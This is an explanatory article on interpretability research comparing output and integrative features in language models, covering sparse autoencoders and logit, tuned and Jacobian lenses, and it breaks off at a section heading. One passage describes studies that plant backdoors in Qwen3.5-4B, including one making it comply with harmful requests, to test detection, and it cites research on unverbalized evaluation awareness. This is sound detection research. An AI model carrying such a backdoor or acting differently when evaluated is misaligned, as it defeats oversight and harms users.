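# How features near a language model's output differ from features in its middle layers

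## Layers, features and the distinction in question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every entry in its vocabulary a score for coming next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to sixty or more in large ones. Interpretability researchers study what each layer contributes. Much of what they find in the last few layers pushes the model towards a particular next word. In the middle layers they find what look more like intermediate results, such as the topic of a passage or the nationality of someone it mentions. Researchers have not settled whether late and middle features differ in kind or only in their distance from the output. The question drew wider attention in July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some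 middle-layer representations work like the "global workspace" of cognitive science, a limited store whose contents many specialised processes can use at once.

### From tokens to scores

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It then keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, describes the stream as a long central wire connected to every layer. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so earlier content stays unless a later layer subtracts it.

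Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Only the attention block can bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position using only that vector. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts it into one score per vocabulary token.

Researchers say that a component "reads" a direction from the residual stream if its input weights respond to that direction, and "writes" a direction to the stream if its output adds that direction to the vector. Because models differ in depth, Gurnee and colleagues number layers on a relative scale from 0 to 100, so L38 is 38% of the way through the model.

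### Features and how researchers find them

A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own. The hidden units inside an MLP block, its neurons, are more likely to have one, because the block applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes few problems as long as few features are active at once. On this view, the natural unit is the feature, a direction in a layer's activations that represents something, such as a concept, a grammatical role or a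 tendency to output a particular word.

The usual tool for recovering such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do*, describe it in two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths,

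$$z = \sigma(b_{\text{enc}} + xW_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. A decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up the rows of a second matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by the strength of its feature:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}.$$

The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The Gemma SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 16,000 dictionary entries for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. On average, between 59 and 141 entries are active at a time, depending on the layer.

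Each SAE feature has two halves: a column of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when the feature activates, and a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction the active feature adds to the reconstruction. To delete feature $i$, a researcher subtracts $z_i$ times that row from the residual stream. Most earlier work identified a feature with its decoder row alone. Liu and Deng keep both halves, reasoning that a feature may have a clear meaning in the encoder and none in the decoder, or the reverse. This matters here because what activates a feature can differ from what the feature changes.

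### Where the idea came from

The current form of the idea that early and late layers do opposite jobs comes from the same 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. They replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks with one that encourages each neuron to respond to a single thing. In blinded tests on models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that a human judge could explain after a minute or two rose from roughly 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%.

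A pattern across layers became visible once neurons were easier to interpret. Early neurons often assembled words out of tokens. One activated on "ing" when it completed "Trending", and three others each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch and Afrikaans). Middle neurons represented more abstract things, such as numbers that count people rather than anything else. Near the output, neurons seemed to reverse the early process by turning words back into tokens. One in the last layer activated on the token "st" and raised the score of "rag" to help produce "stragglers", and another used "n" to promote "app" for "nappies". The early process was named de-tokenisation and the late one re-tokenisation.

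The researchers relied on examples they had come across while exploring. They gave no count of how many neurons of each type each layer held, and they described the layout as very preliminary. They later added a caveat that they had become more pessimistic about judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most, because those texts show little about what the neuron does when it activates weakly.

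### Two definitions and three claims

An output feature mainly raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations "motor". An integrative feature combines earlier information and acts mainly through what later layers compute from it. Neither definition depends on depth, and the integrative class is very wide. It includes both the early neuron that assembles "Trending" and a middle-layer feature for the subject of a conversation. The workspace interpretation concerns only some integrative features. Output features can also combine information. The "stragglers" neuron, for example, is useful only when the preceding text meets certain conditions. The definitions therefore distinguish features by how they affect the output.

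Discussions of the topic tend to conflate three claims. The first is that certain sorts of features appear at certain depths. The second is that a given feature mainly influences the next-token prediction or mainly provides input to later layers. The third and strongest is that these two functions mark separate kinds of features rather than the ends of a single scale. Writers often cite evidence for a weaker claim as support for a stronger one.

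A feature's layer does not always predict its function, as results from Liu and Deng show. They counted the SAE features whose decoder direction raises the scores of a coherent cluster of tokens. In Google's Gemma-2 models, such features are common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. A researcher who classified features only by the tokens they promote would therefore label many first-layer features as output features, even though they are farthest from the output. These features are probably common in the first layers because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a feature that recognises a token also tends to raise its score. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, the share of such features starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the final layer.

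The same work gives some reason for caution about treating these as separate kinds of feature. Liu and Deng found no natural cut-off on any of their three measures of token coherence, so they set the thresholds at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way up. Features that passed and features that failed also overlapped substantially in how strongly the next layer's attention responded to them. A feature can also be tied to both input and output tokens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary* (2026), features that respond to a single token had decoder directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.674 to that token's input embedding, against 0.392 for features with several meanings. Of the single-token features, 89% also passed a check on whether their strongest output token matched the token they respond to.

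Better evidence for two kinds of feature would be if the features in a layer, sorted by how much of their effect on the scores is immediate, formed two clusters with few features in between. If they were spread smoothly instead, "output" and "integrative" would still be useful, but only as names for the two ends of a range.

### Direct and mediated effects

Most tests rest on a piece of algebra that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out for image-recognition networks. Because every layer only adds, the final vector at a token position equals the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add to it:

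$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the output of layer $k$. Each $f_k$ itself depends on $h_\ell$, so the derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + M_\ell, \qquad M_\ell = \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{k>\ell} f_k.$$

Suppose a feature has direction $d$ and a researcher adds a small amount $\varepsilon d$ at layer $\ell$. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the next-token scores change by

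$$\varepsilon\, W_U d \;+\; \varepsilon\, W_U M_\ell\, d.$$

The identity matrix $I$ gives the direct effect, $W_U d$, which is the change that reaches the scores through the residual stream even if no later layer responds. $M_\ell$ gives the mediated effect, $W_U M_\ell d$, which is the change in the scores due to what later layers compute in response.

*J-Space* uses the example of a prompt that asks how many legs the web-spinning animal has. If a middle-layer feature stands for the spider, its direct effect would mostly be to raise the score of the word "spider", which is the wrong answer. It can raise the score of "eight" only through later layers that map the animal to its leg count, whereas an output feature for "eight" raises that score directly.

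The direct effect scales exactly with the size of the change, but the mediated effect scales this way only for small changes. Because $M_\ell$ varies from prompt to prompt, some methods average it. The Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer vectors into words, averages such derivatives over many prompts and over present and future positions.

Some of the link between depth and function follows from the algebra alone. No layers follow the last one, so $M_\ell$ is zero there and every feature acts directly, whatever it stands for. Elhage and colleagues used this in a one-layer model, where a neuron's output weights times the unembedding give its whole effect on the scores, apart from normalisation. One neuron that activated on base64 text (a way of encoding data as mixed letters and digits) raised the scores of random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words. Since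 late features act directly partly by construction, the question is whether features change more sharply with depth than the falling number of remaining layers would predict.

A change to $h_\ell$ at one token can affect later positions only through attention, because the residual stream carries a vector upwards only at its own position. The derivative of the final vector at a later token therefore contains no identity term, unlike the derivative at the same token. A feature that mainly affects words several tokens ahead will appear to have no effect in a test that multiplies its direction by $W_U$.

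All of this ignores the final normalisation. He and colleagues point out that the identity term is exact only if the main path uses nothing but addition. If each layer also multiplied the path by some factor, the product of those factors would replace $I$. Transformers generally use only addition on the path between layers, then rescale the whole vector at the end. That rescaling depends on everything in the vector, so deleting one contribution can enlarge the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect by removing attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Rescaling alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. This figure is rough because the ratios were so noisy that the researchers capped each one between 0 and 100%.

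Later layers can also counteract a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer led another to compensate, and late MLP layers tended to lower the score of the most likely token. Deleting a feature may therefore barely change the output even if its direct effect was large, because the mediated effect can offset it.

### Criteria for telling the types apart

Researchers have proposed five main criteria.

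| Criterion | A common measurement | Expected of an output feature | Expected of an integrative feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates it | The texts on which it is most active, or the token embeddings that match its encoder | Contexts that nearly fix the next token | A concept or relation spread over several earlier tokens |
| Direct effect | Its direction times $W_U$ | Large, on a few related tokens | Small or scattered |
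| Mediated effect | The change in scores when later layers respond, minus the direct part | Small | Large |
| Persistence | How often the same content recurs at nearby positions | Changes from token to token | Lasts over many tokens |
| Later readers | How strongly later MLP blocks and attention heads respond to its direction | Few | Many |

A large direct effect on an output token may have no practical influence on the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study by Anthropic researchers, examines a one-layer model without normalisation, so direct effects can be calculated exactly. When the current token is "IN" in capitals, the strongest direct effect is to promote "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths almost always outweigh this effect, and when it does change the prediction, it makes it worse. The researchers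 attribute such weights to superposition, in which many features share few dimensions and some end up promoting unrelated tokens. Discarding the 70% of connections with the least influence on the model's predictions raised its loss by only 0.01 nats. Some large weights do help, including those of a feature for Chinese text in the same model, whose largest weights were on the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

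A feature can persist across many tokens and still only affect the prediction of the next one, as the base64 neuron does in a one-layer model, where it should stay active for as long as the encoded string lasts. Gurnee and colleagues measure persistence by checking how often the top word in their lens recurs at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. A recurring word shows that the content lasts, but the effect of a feature that keeps promoting one type of token would last too.

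Counting the later components that read a feature comes closest to the idea of an integrative feature, but it is also the hardest to do well. Liu and Deng project a feature's decoder row onto the next layer's attention weights, which misses any component beyond that layer that reads it. Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly the next MLP block amplifies a direction compared with random ones, and separately look for attention heads that copy it to other positions. They call the MLP measure a first approximation because a block's response in ordinary use also depends on what else the activation contains.

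## Reading each layer through the model's vocabulary

Multiplying a feature's direction by $W_U$ gives its direct effect on the token scores. A lens does much the same to a whole residual-stream vector, turning one from a middle layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Much of the evidence that middle layers hold intermediate results comes from such lists. But different lenses produce different lists from the same vector, so interpreting a list requires knowing how its lens works.

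### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ as if it had come out of the last layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

"Norm" is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The formula skips every layer after $\ell$, so it captures only the direct effect of what $h_\ell$ contains. The logit lens works when that content lies along directions that $W_U$ reads. Only the last layers have to use those directions, so a middle layer can store "spider" along any direction that later layers can use, and the logit lens may then return unrelated tokens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, summarise earlier findings by Belrose and colleagues that the logit lens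 favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this mismatch. It has a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and a trained offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens until its probabilities match the full model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible, so the lens is designed to predict the model's output from an earlier layer.

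### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) also inserts a matrix, but one that comes from the model's own derivatives instead of from training:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To build $J_\ell$, a researcher runs a prompt through the model and calculates how a tiny change to the layer-$\ell$ vector at position $t$ would change the final vector at $t$ and at each later position $t'$. This gives a matrix of derivatives for each pair of positions. Averaging over the pairs, and then over many prompts, gives one matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, although ten were enough for the lens to beat the other two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives up to the second-to-last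 layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the published code differs slightly from the formula. It adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt, whose activations are atypical.

The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell = I$. For the present token, each matrix in the J-lens average is the $I + M_\ell$ from the algebra of direct and mediated effects. The J-lens therefore adds an average mediated effect to the direct effect that the logit lens measures. If a concept ranks high in the J-lens but low in the logit lens at the same layer, its high rank comes mostly from what later layers do with it. The J-lens is therefore well suited to finding integrative features, but the averaging limits which ones it can find.

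Suppose a toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "8", (−1, 0) for "6" and (0, 1) for "spider". A middle-layer feature for spiders has the direction $v$ = (0, 1). Later layers respond to this feature by adding (2, 0) if the question is how many legs a spider has, or (−2, 0) if the question is about a spider that has lost two legs.

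| | Final vector | "8" | "6" | "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spider | (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Spider missing two legs | (−2, 1) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Derivatives from either prompt alone would put an answer at the top of the list. Averaging the derivatives from both prompts cancels the two answers and leaves only "spider", because the feature raises the score of "spider" in both.

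The cancellation depends on the mix of prompts. If the first kind were three times as common as the second, the average vector would be (1, 1) and "8" would tie with "spider". A J-lens can therefore list a frequent consequence of a concept alongside the concept's name. It can also miss a feature that has no stable effect on any word, however heavily the model relies on it, because the feature's effects cancel in the average.

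Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Leaving aside the present token, they show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction is the product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, how consistent that effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. In the toy case, the effect has length $\sqrt{5}$ in each prompt but its average over prompts has length 1, so the context factor is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

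They tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on synthetic sequences. Several hidden states generated each sequence, and the researchers varied one factor at a time between the states. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in nearly every run, though the results were noisier for the factor that concerns context. They did not test these rankings in a full-sized language model. But the second factor follows from the averaging itself, so the J-lens favours content that lasts for many tokens, such as a topic, over content that changes with every word, such as syntax. The lens is therefore partly responsible when its readings from the middle layers are persistent.

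### The J-space

Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector at each layer, $v_i = J_\ell^\top w_i$, where $w_i$ is the token's row in $W_U$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that small changes in the direction of $v_i$ raise the token's average score fastest, provided $w_i$ includes the linear part of the final normalisation.

The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so unrestricted sums of J-lens vectors may be able to reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts. They define the J-space at a layer as the set

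$$\Big\{\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\; |S| \le k\Big\},$$

where $S$ is a set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Geometrically this is a collection of many narrow cones, one for each choice of tokens, and it is not a subspace in the usual sense. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the set, which the researchers approximate with a search algorithm. Everything left over is the non-J-space component.

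The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the averaging can explain almost any share of the variance, so this figure has little bearing on how important the J-space is. Gurnee and colleagues define a J-space at every layer, including those where the readings are mostly noise, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term for the range of layers where the lens works best.

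### Effects on the present token and on later ones

The average in $J_\ell$ combines a vector's effect on the prediction at its own position with its effects on later predictions. Gurnee and colleagues also computed the two separately. The "self-only" lens keeps $t' = t$ and ignores attention between positions, so it is closer to the logit lens. The "future-only" lens keeps $t' > t$ and captures only effects that reach later positions through attention. They found fairly similar results across their variants. If output and integrative features were cleanly separate, one might hope that the self-only lens would show mostly upcoming words and the future-only lens mostly concepts.

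Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried the same split on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They used the six kinds of prompt from the original work, each with a known intermediate concept, and built every lens from the same 200 texts. For each prompt, they counted the layer and position pairs where the concept was among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Derivatives used | All six kinds | Two-step facts | Order of operations | Multilingual |
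|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and future | 18.71 | 16.58 | 12.82 | 40.07 |
| Present only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 12.75 | 33.61 |
| Future only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 6.24 | 30.44 |

Dropping the future effects loses only about 9% of the readings overall. Dropping the present effects loses about 20%, including half of those on order of operations but none on two-step facts. The future-only lens also became worse at anticipating the next word. Yan and colleagues had expected to separate the two abilities, but concluded that they are more tightly linked than the derivatives had suggested.

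This is only weak evidence against there being two kinds of feature, because a "spider" feature at the last token of a question influences the answer at that same token through the layers above it, so the self-only lens also captures integrative effects. The researchers also describe the work as unfinished. Another of their findings may be more useful in practice. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives, and a lens built from only the largest 20% raised the average count from 18.71 to 22.14.

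### How the three lenses compare

For the main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a concept that is neither in the input nor the next word of the output. The sets cover two-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. This intermediate concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, at one chosen position. The score is the area under the recovery curve as $k$ grows, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the intermediate concept first would score 1.

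The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

This ranking test favors some lenses over others. An intermediate counts if it appears at any layer, so a lens whose list changes from layer to layer has more chances to include it than one that repeats the same answer. The correct intermediate also always differs from the output in these prompts, which puts a lens that predicts the output at a disadvantage.

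Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They removed each lens's direction for the intermediate from the residual stream and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one intermediate for another also changed the answer more often along J-lens directions, in all three model sizes. These results are better evidence than the rankings because they concern what the model uses. But the J-lens was likely to have some advantage, because it is built from derivatives and so favours directions that later layers respond to.

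Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text, and found four ranges of depth.

| Relative depth | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L33 | Vectors nearly orthogonal, and neither list is meaningful | Vectors close to the logit lens's (cosine about 0.9), but a different list |
| L38–L58 | Cosine rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but only the J-lens regularly shows intermediates | Already tends to show the eventual output |
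| L62–L92 | The logit lens begins to show intermediates too, and the two lists converge | Still tends to show the eventual output |
| Last few layers | Both show the next token | Agrees with both |

The agreement in the last few layers is partly a matter of construction, since few later layers remain for a lens to correct for.

Layers L62–L92 are more informative because the logit lens shows many of the same unspoken intermediates there, even though it involves no averaging or training. The vectors in those layers must therefore have a sizeable direct effect on words that the model is not about to say. A "spider" feature in this range would look like an output feature if judged only by its direct effect. This fits a gradual scale between the two types of feature better than a sharp division.

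### Why the best forecast shows the fewest intermediates

The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is then the best of the three at every depth, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the model had to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". As depth increased, the top J-lens token went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. At that depth the vector may contain little more than signs that the answer will be a colour, but training rewards the tuned lens for guessing the likeliest colour and penalises it for showing "Mars", which the model is not about to say. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's list,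 behind likely outputs.

In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its trained offset $b_\ell$. Removing the offset made the two lenses' predictions almost identical. The offset is the same for every prompt, and in effect it encodes which tokens are common.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the difference between a correlational lens and a causal one. But Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged derivatives in $J_\ell$ would equal the matrix from a linear regression that predicts the average of the present and future final vectors from $h_\ell$. The causal average and the correlational fit would then be the same, and the tuned lens would do worse because of the target it is trained to predict. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few enormous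 values, so the equality may not hold even approximately. It is still unclear how much of the gap between the two lenses comes from using derivatives and how much from the choice of target.

### English words in other languages

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used lenses to study multilingual models and reported that the models pass through a stage that resembles English before producing a word in the target language. This suggested that a middle layer could hold the meaning of an answer before later layers determined its form, a distinction similar to the one between integrative and output features.

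Studies using the J-lens found similar results. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and finally the Chinese answer. The English entries affected the output, since replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The researchers interpret this as the model in some sense thinking in English. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found intermediates at more layers and positions on multilingual prompts than on any of the other five kinds of prompt.

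But averaging could produce English words even if the underlying feature belonged to no language. Suppose a feature for bigness raises "big" in English prompts and the Chinese word in Chinese prompts. If most of the prompts behind $J_\ell$ are in English, "big" will dominate the average, just as "8" rises in the toy case when one kind of prompt is more common. The problem is likely to be acute for lenses built from WikiText, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, which Yan and colleagues used. The logit lens doesn't average over prompts, so if Wendler and colleagues used it, their finding doesn't depend on averaging. Even then, an English token at the top of a list shows only that the nearest label is English. The swap shows that the model uses the direction with that label, which could be true whether the feature is English or belongs to no language. If "big" still came first in a J-lens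 built from Chinese text alone, the case that the feature is English would be much stronger.

### Tests on open-weight models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers have had to test the lens on other models. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* repeats the spider example on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. These results match the original account well, but they come from a single prompt.

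Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the J-lens helps identify backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, such as giving a fixed reply or steering the answer towards a topic. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors and extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. They then decoded these directions with the J-lens and the logit lens, and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. The median rank across layers was better with the J-lens in 10 of 12 settings. The J-lens rarely helped when they combined the layers into one ranking, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. When they decoded differences in activations instead of weights, it helped with the fixed-reply and topic backdoors but not with one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

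A refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, did better. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each, and combines the eight matrices using fitted weights. It also calculates the derivatives differently to limit noise. On weight differences, it beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and ranked a word for the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of them. However, the fitted weights are chosen to make known intermediates readable on a set of tasks, so success on similar tasks would not be independent evidence that middle layers hold intermediates in a readable form.

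*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a weaker result. It used J-lens readings from just before a model's reply to predict whether a particular marker would appear in the reply, on four benchmarks. Anthropic's readout had a median area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A readout based on a longer list of words reached 0.717, although it was still near chance on one benchmark. The activations evidently held more relevant information than the first readout captured, and someone who tried only that readout might have concluded that there was almost nothing to find.

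None of these studies repeats the original comparison at scale. Yan and colleagues tested unspoken intermediates without a logit lens or tuned lens baseline. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens as a baseline, but they mostly looked for words related to what the backdoor makes the model say, which is closer to a test of output features. Evidence for the claim that the J-lens shows unspoken steps better than simpler lenses therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models and prompts.

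### What a decoded word can mean

Even a clear reading has three possible explanations. The word may name a concept that later layers are using. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer. The word may also be a draft of the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too, and that they have no principled definition separating workspace representations from motor ones. Finally, the word may be a trace that the task does not need. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens both when the model continued a Spanish passage and when it named the language, but replacing it with "French" affected only the naming. The list of tokens looks the same in all three cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

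The lists also leave out how concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about how many legs a spider has or from a story about eight spiders with injured legs.

A lens that reads out single tokens can also miss concepts with longer names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which could be the beginning of "photoperiodism" or of many other words. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for all other words and adjusted for how activations normally vary. On 126 two-step prompts whose intermediate concepts had names one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well on single tokens and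 much worse on longer names, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens is built from activations recorded when the model is about to say the word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

The "oracle lens", a method that takes more compute, trains a second model to describe an activation in short phrases. For Claude Haiku 4.5 at L67, these phrases were mostly continuations of the text. At boundaries such as full stops and line breaks, they were often comments on the situation instead, such as the name of the error that buggy code would cause. If the phrases are accurate, the balance between upcoming words and more abstract content depends on position in the text as well as layer.

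The absence of readable words in the first third of the model is also hard to interpret. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form the J-lens cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Later results suggest that the lens is at least partly responsible. Yan and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-8B, a single linear map is least accurate for the layers furthest from the output, where the most nonlinear computation remains. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the R-Lens, a variant that limits the build-up of error in calculating the derivatives, reads earlier layers more cleanly. *U-Space* itself reads each model at two-thirds of its depth, based on Gurnee and colleagues' account of where the J-lens works best. Studies that use this setting cannot show whether readable content begins earlier.

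## Measuring how representations change with depth

A word list from a lens describes one layer on one prompt. To divide a model into early, middle and late layers, researchers need numbers they can calculate at every layer and compare. Some of these numbers come from the J-lens, and others from the activations alone. A boundary that appears only through a lens may be a property of the lens rather than of the model.

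### Three blocks in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors at each layer with those at every other layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The calculation starts with one table per layer. $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vectors for tokens $i$ and $j$ at one layer, and $K'_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vectors for the same two tokens at the other. Centring subtracts the average of each row and column and adds back the overall average. With a tilde marking the centred tables,

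$$\text{CKA}(K, K') = \frac{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

CKA is in effect a correlation between two tables of similarities. Suppose at one layer "cat" and "dog" share a vector, and "red" and "blue" share another. If a second layer forms the same two groups, CKA is 1, even if the vectors are different. If the second layer groups "cat" with "red" and "dog" with "blue", CKA is 0.

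In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison produced three blocks of layers with similar geometry. The early block covers roughly the first third of the model, and it is followed by a long middle block and a small late one. Gurnee and colleagues label them "sensory", "workspace" and "motor", based on an argument about the first and last layers. Vectors at the last layer must encode next-token predictions, and vectors at the first layer can't mean much because only the current token is available there. Any workspace-like properties should therefore appear only in the middle block. This argument assumes that the other layers in the early and late blocks resemble the first and last layers, and it doesn't show that the middle block has workspace-like properties.

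CKA also ignores rotation, so a block is only limited evidence about function. A later component has fixed input weights, so it might respond to "cat" in one layer's representation but not in another's, even if CKA between the two layers is 1.

### Four statistics from the lens

Gurnee and colleagues calculated four statistics at each layer to describe the blocks further. The simplest is next-token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's top-ranked token is among the top $k$ tokens in the J-lens.

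Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. For $n$ token scores $s_i$ with average $\bar s$, it is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, which makes it zero for a bell curve. If one token out of 100 scores 10 and the other 99 score 0, the excess kurtosis is about 95. If fifty tokens score +1 and fifty score −1, it is −2, the lowest possible value. Kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution, so it is the same whether the token scoring far above the rest is "Mars" or a meaningless fragment.

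The third statistic is the persistence of the top word from one position to the next, as described earlier. Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors. If the vectors for all tokens lay on a plane in a 2,000-dimensional stream, two dimensions would capture all the variance and the fraction would be 0.1%.

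| Statistic | Before about L38 | L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero in most layers | Steps up at the start, then rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Rises from the start of the range | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word | Near the shuffled level | Rises sharply, then peaks | Falls back towards the shuffled level |
| Effective dimension | Small | Rises sharply until the vectors span most of the stream | Rises again, by less |

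Gurnee and colleagues interpret the rise in kurtosis as the point where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, and the late jump in accuracy as the point where the vectors begin to drive the next word. The second interpretation is safer because accuracy directly measures agreement with the output. Kurtosis is harder to interpret because it falls in the last few layers, just as the readouts become most accurate. A drop in kurtosis therefore doesn't always mean a loss of content.

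### How much of the pattern comes from the lens

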